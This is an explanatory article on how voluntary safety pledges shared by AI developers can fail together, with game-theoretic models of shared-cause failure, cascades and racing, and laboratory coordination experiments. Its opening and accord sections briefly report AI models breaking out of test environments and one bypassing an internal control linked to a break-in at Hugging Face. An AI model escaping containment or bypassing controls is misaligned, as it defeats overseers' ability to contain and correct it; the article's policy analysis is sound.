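# How safety commitments shared by several AI developers can fail together

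## Safety arrangements among AI developers and what joint failure means

In 2026, AI models from four developers reached real computer systems through a test environment that one outside evaluator ran. Each developer had its own safeguards, but all four relied on that evaluator to contain the models during the tests.

A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) makes many safety decisions alone. It also relies on arrangements it does not control: pledges it signed alongside its rivals, outside testers who also work for those rivals, and safety policies that resemble one another because the companies wrote them in response to the same requests. A safety promise is a coordinated commitment if several developers make it together, or make it separately in similar terms because the others do. The three best-known commitments of this kind are voluntary,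 and none sets a penalty for breaking it.

### The three joint pledges

President Joe Biden's administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023. The first seven companies to make them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test the security of their systems, to work toward sharing information, and to develop technology that detects AI-generated content. They also made promises about insider threats, research into risks to society,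 and public reporting of what their systems can do.

No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, and there was no stated penalty for breaking them. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. After the 2024 presidential election, reporters for FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the pledge. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Both companies may have kept every promise, but their silence suggests that a signatory could let its pledge lapse without telling anyone, while the others kept assuming it still held.

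The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were ten North American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In the policy, the company had to assess what its model could do, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below them, and then state what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

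The Seoul text is much weaker on outside checking. A company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders take part. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops if they give their reasons publicly, but the text states no consequence for a company that doesn't.

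The most recent of the three is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, 2026). Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were original signatories of all three pledges.

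The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into technical systems.
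- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes whatever is wrong.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they did not rule out the four layers eventually becoming law.

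According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the six companies already did much of this, and it had not always worked. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, had bypassed an internal control meant to keep it off the web. The value of an audit depends on the auditor, and each company picks its own. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The six companies could use six auditors with six methods, or all use the same auditor, and still meet the Accord's terms.

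The Accord is not legally enforceable. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". In the same article, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. Concern for reputation may deter some breaches, since a named executive signed for each company. But a breach can damage a company's reputation only if outsiders learn of it, and under the Accord the auditors' findings go to the company's own board.

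Dates came two months later. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to the following:

- By 31 December 2026, each forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls.
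- By 31 January 2027, each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are to audit, so at first they may have little to measure a company against except its own plans. It is unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six or a separate one for each.

The signatories wrote in the Accord's opening that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. The four layers follow from this view. Each operates within one company or under contract to it, and only the regular meetings concern the companies as a group. No one is assigned to check whether the six companies' controls depend on the same supplier, test or assumption.

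Zuckerberg had defended a similar division of responsibility earlier that month. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces significant liability if it does not. He added that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent for several months without asking others to do the same, as Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He was answering Amodei's proposal that the leading developers agree, with help from governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects instead that coordination would let a few powerful companies from one country write the rules for everybody.

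Zuckerberg's position seems sound for dangers that one company can remove on its own, and the Muse delay is a fair example. It is much less useful when the weakness involves several companies, because even a developer that is conscientious about its own models may not know what its rivals' safeguards depend on.

### Safety frameworks and third-party evaluators

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The developer picks a kind of severe harm, identifies the capability that would make it feasible, tests new models for that capability, and applies stricter safeguards if a model has it. An early version of Google's framework set one threshold at a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. The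 developer writes these rules, judges whether a model has met them, and can rewrite them later. Some frameworks also have a conditional clause, which lets the developer loosen its safeguards if competitors lack comparable ones. Because the Seoul signatories all worked from one outline, their frameworks may share its gaps. The Seoul text does not specifically address a developer's internal use of its own unreleased models, so a framework could follow every point and still miss the risks of that use.

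A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models for dangerous capabilities. The developer gives it access to a model, often before release. The evaluator sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, in a test environment, a group of computers that should be cut off from real systems. Then it reports how far the model got. An evaluator's findings depend heavily on its access to the model. When Google shared a Gemini model with the British government's AI safety institute before release, it provided only a version with safety training and filters in place, so the tests could show little about what the model could do without them. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would give evaluators much more, "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman, the chief executive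 of OpenAI, said his company would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that such auditing would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the companies settle their measures and make them public. One worry is that evaluators may not be independent of the developers whose models they test. Another is that an evaluator with several clients may repeat the same mistakes with each of them because it uses the same methods.

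### Joint failure and its four forms

A joint failure is a lapse at several developers that occurs because their safeguards depend on one another or on something they share. This reference uses its own classification of joint failures into four forms, and a real case may fit more than one.

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. Suppose three developers use the same set of questions to test whether a model could help someone make a toxin. An error in the scoring makes dangerous models look harmless, and each developer releases one. The second and third approvals add almost no evidence of safety, because the same error affects all three tests. An outside observer might still take more comfort from three approvals than from one, because they look separate.

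A cascade happens when one party's relaxation gives the next party a reason or permission to relax. For example, one developer releases a model without an expensive safeguard. A second developer's framework allows it to drop the same safeguard once a rival has done so, and a third then points to the other two. *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein* (Zee News, 2026) quotes Altman criticising companies for the attitude that "we'll only be responsible if other companies are responsible", and he seems to have had this pattern in mind. The attitude has some justification, because a developer that keeps an expensive safeguard alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the world may be no safer. But if every company adopts a rule that is sensible for each one, a lapse by one can lead the others to lapse too.

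An unassigned task is a safety task that every party needs done but no party was given. For example, a fraud ring might split its work between two developers' models so that neither company sees enough to be alarmed. Each company assumes that someone else is combining the evidence, but nobody is. This form of joint failure is hard to find by audit because no safeguard has broken, and an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its promises will find that it kept them all. The Accord can leave such tasks unassigned because its controls apply only within each company.

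Joint erosion is the gradual weakening of standards across a group, in which each step seems acceptable compared with the last. Suppose five developers compare their pre-release checks every quarter, and each drops whichever check the fewest others still run. After three years, the lists are half as long, and nobody has objected to any single cut. Erosion resembles a cascade, and the two can happen at the same time. In a cascade, one can identify the step that set off the next, but erosion may have no such step because the group's sense of what is normal shifts. An observer who compares the companies only with one another will miss this shift, and needs a fixed standard from before it began.

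If one signatory skips a test it promised to run and the others carry on testing, the failure is not joint. The breach may be very serious, and it may later start a cascade, but it has not yet weakened anyone else's safeguards. Several breaches at the same time need not be joint either. Two developers might miss the same publication deadline in the same month, one because its lawyers objected and the other because it was short of staff. A rough test is whether the lapses would still have happened together if the companies had not been linked. The two late reports would still have coincided, but the lapses involving the faulty toxin questions almost certainly would not.

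The test for joint failure is hard to apply in some cases because rival companies always share something, such as customers and pressure to release early. If commercial pressure alone counted, nearly every pair of lapses in the industry would be a joint failure and the term would be useless. The companies must therefore share something that the safeguards themselves depend on, such as a safety test, a supplier, an assumption about who does what, or a rival's conduct if a company's own rules refer to it.

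Counting incidents cannot show whether failures at different developers are connected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had by the time of the Accord disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments. Whether any two of those cases are connected depends on what the environments had in common, and finding that out requires records from more than one company.

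### Three meanings of "no single responsible party"

After a joint failure, someone usually says that no single party was responsible. This can mean three things, and each calls for a different response.

Joint failure can happen without anyone being at fault. For example, five developers might adopt a safeguard that every specialist they consult considers sound, and a technique that no one had foreseen might then defeat it at all five. The useful response is to change the arrangement, perhaps so that the five no longer rely on one method. A careless company will also say that nobody could have known, so the claim needs evidence of what people in the field knew at the time.

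Joint failure can mean that several parties were at fault but no single fault was enough to cause the harm. For example, a developer removes a filter because it expects its outside evaluator to catch the same problems, and the evaluator skips that test because it expects the filter to catch them. Each party can truthfully say that its lapse alone would have done no harm. But both are at fault, because each dropped a precaution without checking that the other's was in place.

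Joint failure can also mean that someone was at fault but nobody can identify them. For example, an employee at one of four companies might post an evaluator's confidential test questions online, and later models might learn the answers in training and pass. If all four companies had copies and none logged who opened them, one person may bear the whole fault without anyone being able to show who it was. Better records would help, as would an investigator with the power to demand them, but neither would do much for the five developers whose sound method failed.

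Philosophers and lawyers use "the problem of many hands" to mean the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Not every joint failure raises this problem. If a supplier sells the same test to six developers and hides a flaw it knows about, the failure is joint, but the supplier is to blame. The Accord's sentence on responsibility is poorly suited to that case because it makes each company answerable for its own technology. The six developers would be held responsible for a flaw they could not see, while the supplier, which did not sign the Accord, would not be bound by it.

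## Mathematical models of joint failure

When six developers rely on the same flawed test from one supplier, their safeguards can all fail at once. Simple arithmetic shows how much this shared dependence matters, and similar arithmetic exists for other ways safeguards fail together. Most of it comes from work on other subjects, such as nuclear plants, airline baggage and riots. Only the last of the five models below began as a model of AI development. The examples use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

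### One shared cause: the beta-factor model

Nuclear plants have several copies of important pumps and valves, so that one copy can fail without harm. Multiplying the copies' failure probabilities together overstates this protection, because the copies may share a design, a maintenance crew or a damp room. The beta-factor model corrects for this by attributing a fraction β of each component's failure probability, Q, to a cause that all the components share, and the rest to causes that affect only that component. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, explains that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails. The probability that all n components fail is then roughly βQ, however large n is. If the failures were independent, it would be Qⁿ.

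Suppose four developers each have a 0.05 probability of missing a dangerous capability in a new model. If their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If instead a tenth of each developer's misses come from a faulty test that all four use, that probability rises to about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200. Adding a fifth developer that uses the same test would hardly change this figure, but it would lower the probability under independence to one in 3.2 million.

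Each developer is as reliable in the second case as in the first, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference. The chance that at least one of the four misses the capability falls slightly, from about 18.5% to about 17%, because the failures now tend to happen together. An observer who recorded only whether any developer had failed in each year might therefore conclude that the shared test had made the industry safer.

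The result holds for quite large changes in β. If only one miss in a hundred comes from the shared test, all four developers still fail together about once in 2,000 trials, 80 times as often as if their misses were independent. The result depends more on the assumption that the shared cause defeats every developer. This assumption might be wrong if, for example, one developer runs an extra check and notices that the test's scores look odd. If the shared cause is twice as common but defeats each developer only half the time, all four fail about once in 1,300 trials. Engineers have more elaborate models in which a shared cause can disable two or three components out of four, but these require estimates of more parameters.

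Values of β for nuclear plants come from databases of past component failures. AI developers are few, their models change every few months, and most of their test records are private, so any value of β for them is largely a guess. A more basic difference from plant components such as pumps is that a developer may well change its safeguards in response to a rival changing its own.

### Two stable outcomes: interdependent security

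Companies may have too little reason to pay for protection when part of their risk comes from other companies. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem in *Interdependent Security*, mainly for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline can inspect the bags it checks in, but it usually has no time to inspect bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London uninspected.

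In the simplest version, two identical parties decide once, at the same time, whether to protect themselves. Each knows all the costs and risks and cares only about the average result. An unprotected party has a probability p of suffering a loss L from its own operations. Protection costs c and eliminates this risk, but not the probability q that an unprotected neighbour's hazard causes the loss instead. A party can suffer the loss only once, just as bombs can destroy a plane only once.

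Let p be 0.1, q be 0.3, L be 1,000 and c be 85. Developer A's expected cost then depends on what developer B does:

| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 85 | 85 + 300 = 385 |
| A does not protect | 100 | 100 + (0.9 × 300) = 370 |

If B protects, A should protect too, because that costs A 85 instead of 100. If B does not protect, A should not either, because that costs A 370 instead of 385. The same holds for B. "Both protect" and "neither protects" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. The second costs each developer more than four times as much as the first, but two well-informed and honest developers can still be stuck in it.

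Two outcomes are stable when c lies between pL(1 − q) and pL, here 70 and 100. Whatever the other does, each developer protects itself when c is below 70 and goes unprotected when c is above 100. Protection may still be worthwhile for the pair above 100. If c is 150, for example, each developer pays 150 when both protect and 370 when neither does. But each would save 50 by dropping its protection while the other kept its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but both end up worse off when both defect.

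The two ranges call for different arrangements. At a cost of 85, a pledge without penalties can work if each developer believes the other will keep it. At 150, trust is not enough, because a developer still saves money by dropping its own protection even if it fully trusts its rival. A voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord of September 2026 is therefore much more promising for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones. If the developers don't trust each other, a small penalty may be enough. At a cost of 85, a fine of just over 15 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice whatever the rival did. Kunreuther and Heal also consider making each party liable for the harm it passes on, but they warn that finding the source of a loss can be slow and expensive, since it took many months of forensic work after Lockerbie.

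The effect of adding parties depends on how the hazard spreads. A bomb destroys one plane, so a given dangerous bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. A computer virus can damage every machine on a network. In the network version, with p and q both at 0.1, a party that expects everyone else to be unprotected will pay up to 90 for protection if there are two parties, up to about 73 if there are four, and up to about 35 if there are eleven. This amount approaches zero as the number of parties grows. A flaw in software that many developers use seems more like the virus than the bomb, so a larger industry might find it harder to keep up its standards.

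In the two-developer example, an unprotected party is more likely to harm its neighbour (q = 0.3) than itself (p = 0.1), as can happen when airlines transfer baggage to one another. In the network version, however, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no larger than p. A developer could be more likely to harm others than itself if its poorly guarded model helps criminals attack other companies, but this would be odd for an ordinary software fault.

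The assumption that the loss happens only once matters more. If losses added up, two unprotected developers would each expect to lose 100 + 300 = 400, while a developer that protected itself alone would expect to pay 385. Protecting would then be better whatever the other developer did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. So the model fits a disaster after which further losses would matter little to the company, such as one that leads governments to shut down the whole industry. It fits a run of moderate incidents badly, because each incident adds to the losses and a developer gains from preventing its share of them.

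### Waiting for someone else: the volunteer's dilemma

Suppose several developers find the same hole in a safety tool they all use. One report to the tool's maker would get it fixed for everybody. But the developer that reports it must spend staff time and admit that its own systems were exposed, so each would rather another did it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed such situations and connected them with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in bystanders to emergencies.

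Each of N parties decides whether to report without knowing what the others will do. If at least one reports, everyone gains a benefit U. Each party that reports lowers its own payoff by K, which is smaller than U, and a second report adds no further benefit. If nobody reports, everyone gets nothing. There are N Nash equilibria in which exactly one party reports, one for each possible volunteer. But identical parties that cannot talk have no way to choose among these equilibria, and each prefers one in which another party reports.

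The usual prediction is therefore an equilibrium in which every party reports with the same probability. A party will leave the matter to chance only if reporting and staying silent are equally good for it. Reporting gives U − K for certain. Silence gives U if at least one of the other N − 1 parties reports. If each party stays silent with probability s, the two are equal when

U × (1 − s^(N−1)) = U − K, so s = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

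The chance that nobody reports is s^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost of reporting is one fifth of the benefit, then with two developers, each stays silent 20% of the time, and both do so 4% of the time. With four, each is silent about 58% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is nearly 12%. With six, the figures are about 72% and 14.5%. The chance of complete silence keeps rising as developers join, though it never exceeds 20%. Each new developer might report, but its presence makes the others less likely to, and the second effect is larger.

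An unassigned task can therefore go undone even when its value to each party is five times the burden of doing it. The developers can prevent this with little effort by naming one of themselves in advance, perhaps by rota. The chance that nobody reports then falls to zero, and only one developer bears the burden. Agreeing that everyone will try harder works less well. *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Raub, 2022) gives the reporting probability that would be best for the group if all its members used it. For six developers, this is about 49%, which would cut the chance that nobody reports to under 2%. But a developer that expected the others to keep to this agreement would do better by staying silent.

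The model is less convincing when the parties differ. If reporting would lose one developer a tenth of the benefit and the other half of it, the formula predicts that the first stays silent half the time and the second only a tenth of the time. The developer with the least to lose by reporting becomes the least likely to report, because in this equilibrium each party acts just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and staying silent. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) reports the opposite in two-player experiments, where people who had little to lose by acting usually acted. The model's prediction about group size is also doubtful. According to Raub, experiments often find that each individual is less likely to act in a larger group, but not that it is more common for nobody to act. The predicted rise from 4% to 14.5% is best read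 as a warning about incentives, since real companies may do better.

Real developers can also wait to see whether another developer acts first. Weesie (1994) showed in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when parties can observe one another, each must decide how long to wait before volunteering. For a shared security hole, that would mean a late report instead of none, but a late report may be nearly as bad if attackers find the hole first.

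Two further conditions may not hold among AI developers. First, each developer must know that it has the fault and that others could report it too. A developer that believes the fault is unique to its own systems may fix it quietly, without considering that a report might be useful to others. Second, the cost of reporting, K, must be lower than the benefit, U. If a report could lead to lawsuits or give a rival material for advertising, K may exceed U for every developer. Each developer's best choice is then to stay silent, and naming a reporter in advance will not help unless something also lowers the cost, such as a promise of confidentiality.

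### One relaxation after another: threshold cascades

A developer may keep an expensive safeguard while most of its rivals do, but drop it once enough of them have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied yes-or-no decisions of this kind, such as whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The model predicts the outcome from everyone's thresholds. People with a threshold of zero act first, followed by those whose thresholds have now been reached, and so on until nobody new joins.

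In a simple threshold model, each of five developers will relax a safeguard once a certain number of the others have done so, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first developer relaxes unprompted, the second follows because one other has relaxed, the third because two have, and so on until all five have relaxed. If the first developer's threshold were 1 instead of 0, no developer would relax first and all five would keep the safeguard, even though the other four developers are the same in both cases.

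If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first developer relaxes and the process stops. An outside observer would probably see one reckless company among four responsible ones, rather than the industry without principles they would see in the original case. Yet only one developer's threshold has changed, and by a single step. This is why Granovetter argued that counting preferences cannot explain such outcomes, and that a very small change in the distribution of preferences can make a large difference. A regulator that inferred each company's attitude to safety from its conduct would be badly misled.

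The case in which nobody relaxes is also fragile. Suppose the developer with the highest threshold, 4, loses the safeguard for a month because of a software error. The two developers with a threshold of 1 see one other developer without the safeguard and relax. The remaining two follow. By the time the first developer has fixed the error, the other four have relaxed, which meets its threshold, so it has no reason to restore the safeguard. The error can therefore have the same effect as bad faith by the least scrupulous developer. A developer could guard against this by promising to ignore lapses that a rival is already repairing.

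Interdependent security is one explanation for such thresholds. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended their analysis to parties that differ, and their abstract describes conditions under which one party's change leads the others to change too. In the network version, with p and q at 0.1 and a loss of 1,000, protection is worth up to 100 to a developer if everyone else is protected, 90 if one other is not, 81 if two are not, and about 73 if three are not. Suppose protection costs four developers 105, 95, 85 and 75. Their thresholds are then 0, 1, 2 and 3.

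The developer that pays 105 for protection drops it to save 5. Protection is then worth only 90 to the developer that pays 95, so that developer drops it too, and the other two follow in turn. Each of the four now expects to lose about 344. A subsidy of 6 to the first developer would have kept all four protected. Money spent on the most careful developers would have achieved nothing unless it was enough to make one of them keep its protection after all the others had dropped theirs.

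The conditional clauses in some safety frameworks work somewhat like written thresholds. But the threshold model treats all rivals alike, and a developer will probably care far more about its closest competitor than about a small company in another market. The model also treats relaxing a safeguard as a single visible step. Real safeguards weaken gradually and often in private, so developers react to what they believe their rivals have done. A false rumour that two companies have dropped a test would have the same effect as a true one. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a similar spiral, in which a loss of trust leads one party to stop cooperating and others then stop too. It adds that growing trust can spread the same way, which the threshold model also allows if developers restore a safeguard once enough others have.

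### Knowing too much about rivals: "Racing to the precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that one kind of openness can make things worse, although more openness seems the obvious remedy for a false rumour. In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

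A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, but when µ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

Let there be two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. What they know about capabilities then determines the risk.

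- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own.** A small cut in precaution, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at s = µ/(en), with a maximum of 1. Here that gives s = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.
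- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Here that is x/2, so a team that knows it is weak, with x = 0.6, takes only 0.3 of full precaution. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is one in three.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The stronger team wins, but it must cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to overtake it. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader's precaution is Δ/e, up to 1. A gap of 0.3 therefore means a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%.

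Information raises the risk because teams learn when skimping on safety would help them win. A weak team learns that it can win only by skimping, and a leading team learns that the race is close. A team without this information has to choose for the average case, in which skimping improves its chances too little to justify the danger.

The zero in the first case has limited practical use, because a company could reach it only by not knowing its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers were close to that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. Developers that now test their models constantly are surely further from it. For them, the relevant comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, and which is safer depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk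 is about 78% if each team knows only its own capability and about 67% if capabilities are public.

Adding competitors can also either raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from about 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from about 4.7% to 4.0% if µ is 4. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Reducing enmity never raises the risk.

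These results assume a race with one finish line and a prize for crossing it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, question both assumptions. They point out that companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages may outweigh those of being first. They consider a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. A developer in such a race would still feel pressure to hurry, especially if its lead was small. But it would also expect to deal with the same rivals, customers and regulators again, and could later lose what it gained by being careless. The 2013 model leaves out this possibility because it has no later rounds.

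Askell and colleagues also identify conditions that make cooperation easier, including high trust between developers and limited losses for a company that takes precautions when others do not. They argue for openness about safety work more than about capability. OpenAI recommends that companies reveal what resources they put into safety, because a developer is more likely to take precautions if it is confident that its competitors will. This is consistent with the racing model, in which the dangerous knowledge is about capability. In the interdependent-security example, developers that believed each other's reports about precautions could each pay 85 instead of 370.

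In practice, information about a developer's safeguards is hard to separate from information about its capabilities. A developer that announces it has switched on the strictest safeguards in its safety framework also reveals to its rivals roughly how capable its new model is. An outside body could confirm that each developer's safeguards match its framework without publishing which level applies. This would preserve much of the reassurance while revealing less about each developer's position in the race.

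*Racing to the Precipice* is also limited as a model of joint failure because only the winning team's precautions matter and there is at most one disaster, even if every team cuts its precautions. It is better at explaining why standards fall across an industry than how several developers' safeguards fail at once. It describes each team reducing its safety slightly in response to the others until no team would gain by reducing it further, which is close to joint erosion.

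### Possible without bad faith, but how likely?

In each of these models, the group can reach a bad outcome even though nobody lies, breaks a promise or wishes for harm. A failure across several companies therefore need not involve a conspiracy or a villain, though the models can't rule out bad intent in a particular case. A developer that had always meant to drop a safeguard, and was waiting for a rival to go first, would behave exactly like one that dropped it reluctantly under pressure. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the company, such as records of what its managers knew and considered.

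The models help much less with estimating likelihood. The beta-factor model calculates a probability from a guess about β, and changing that guess from a tenth to a hundredth changes the result from once in 200 trials to once in 2,000. In the interdependent-security example, lowering the cost of protection from 85 to 69 removes the bad outcome entirely. Changing one developer's threshold by one step can make the difference between five developers relaxing and none. For AI developers, there are at best rough estimates of these quantities, and the companies that know most about them have commercial reasons not to share what they know.

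Some of the quantities would be fairly easy to find out, however. Developers could list the tests, suppliers and software they share, which would at least show where failures could have a common cause. They could also say in advance which rival's conduct would lead them to loosen a safeguard, and how they would verify that conduct before acting. Enmity is harder to measure, since an executive who would rather risk a disaster than lose to a competitor is unlikely to say so in a survey.

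## Experiments on cooperation, shared responsibility and auditing

Mathematical models show how a group could fail if its members respond to incentives in a certain way. Researchers have tested whether people do respond that way, usually by having students play games for real money. Five experiments seem especially relevant to safety arrangements among AI developers, though none had participants play AI developers. Four took place in laboratories, and the fifth involved industrial plants and their auditors in India.

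### When the least careful member sets the level

Some protections are only as strong as the weakest party's effort. If four developers hold copies of the same confidential test questions, the one that guards them worst determines whether they leak. Economists call this a weakest-link or minimum-effort game, and Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known experiment on it. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff for each round, in dollars, as

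0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A student who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. There are seven Nash equilibria, one for each number that everyone could choose. Everyone prefers the one at 7, and no student can profit by cheating the others.

First-round choices varied widely, and the experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round. Effort still fell, and within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing the lowest level. In some sessions the experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% of students were choosing 7, the highest level. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds. Nearly perfect cooperation had not created a lasting habit, which is a bad sign for any scheme that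 subsidises a safeguard for a year or two and expects developers to keep it afterwards.

Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, though pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. A simple calculation suggests why group size matters. If a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If each of them independently has a 95% chance of choosing 7, the chance that they all do is 95% in a pair but about 49% in a group of fifteen. It would be 77% for the six companies in the White House Accord and 46% for the sixteen original Seoul signatories.

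Several teams have replicated the collapse, with groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, list four replications with the original payoffs and more with similar ones. But they also list many ways in which experimenters have prevented it:

- Players announce what they intend to do, even though nothing binds them to it.
- The group starts small and grows slowly, and newcomers learn how well it has done so far.
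- The reward for everyone choosing high effort goes up, or the cost of effort goes down.
- Players in small groups see everyone's choices instead of only the lowest, although the evidence for this one is mixed.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They reason that most of these remedies make the game more like real life, where people talk and meet again. This seems right, and AI developers can certainly talk to each other. But the survey does not count failures among real organisations, and Devetag and Ortmann accept that it cannot settle how common they are. Developers also lack some of the conditions that helped in the experiments, since a company can rarely see how much effort its rivals put into a safeguard. Slow growth is perhaps the most useful remedy for them. Two or three developers could get a shared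 safeguard working before inviting the rest, whereas the Seoul commitments began with sixteen signatories.

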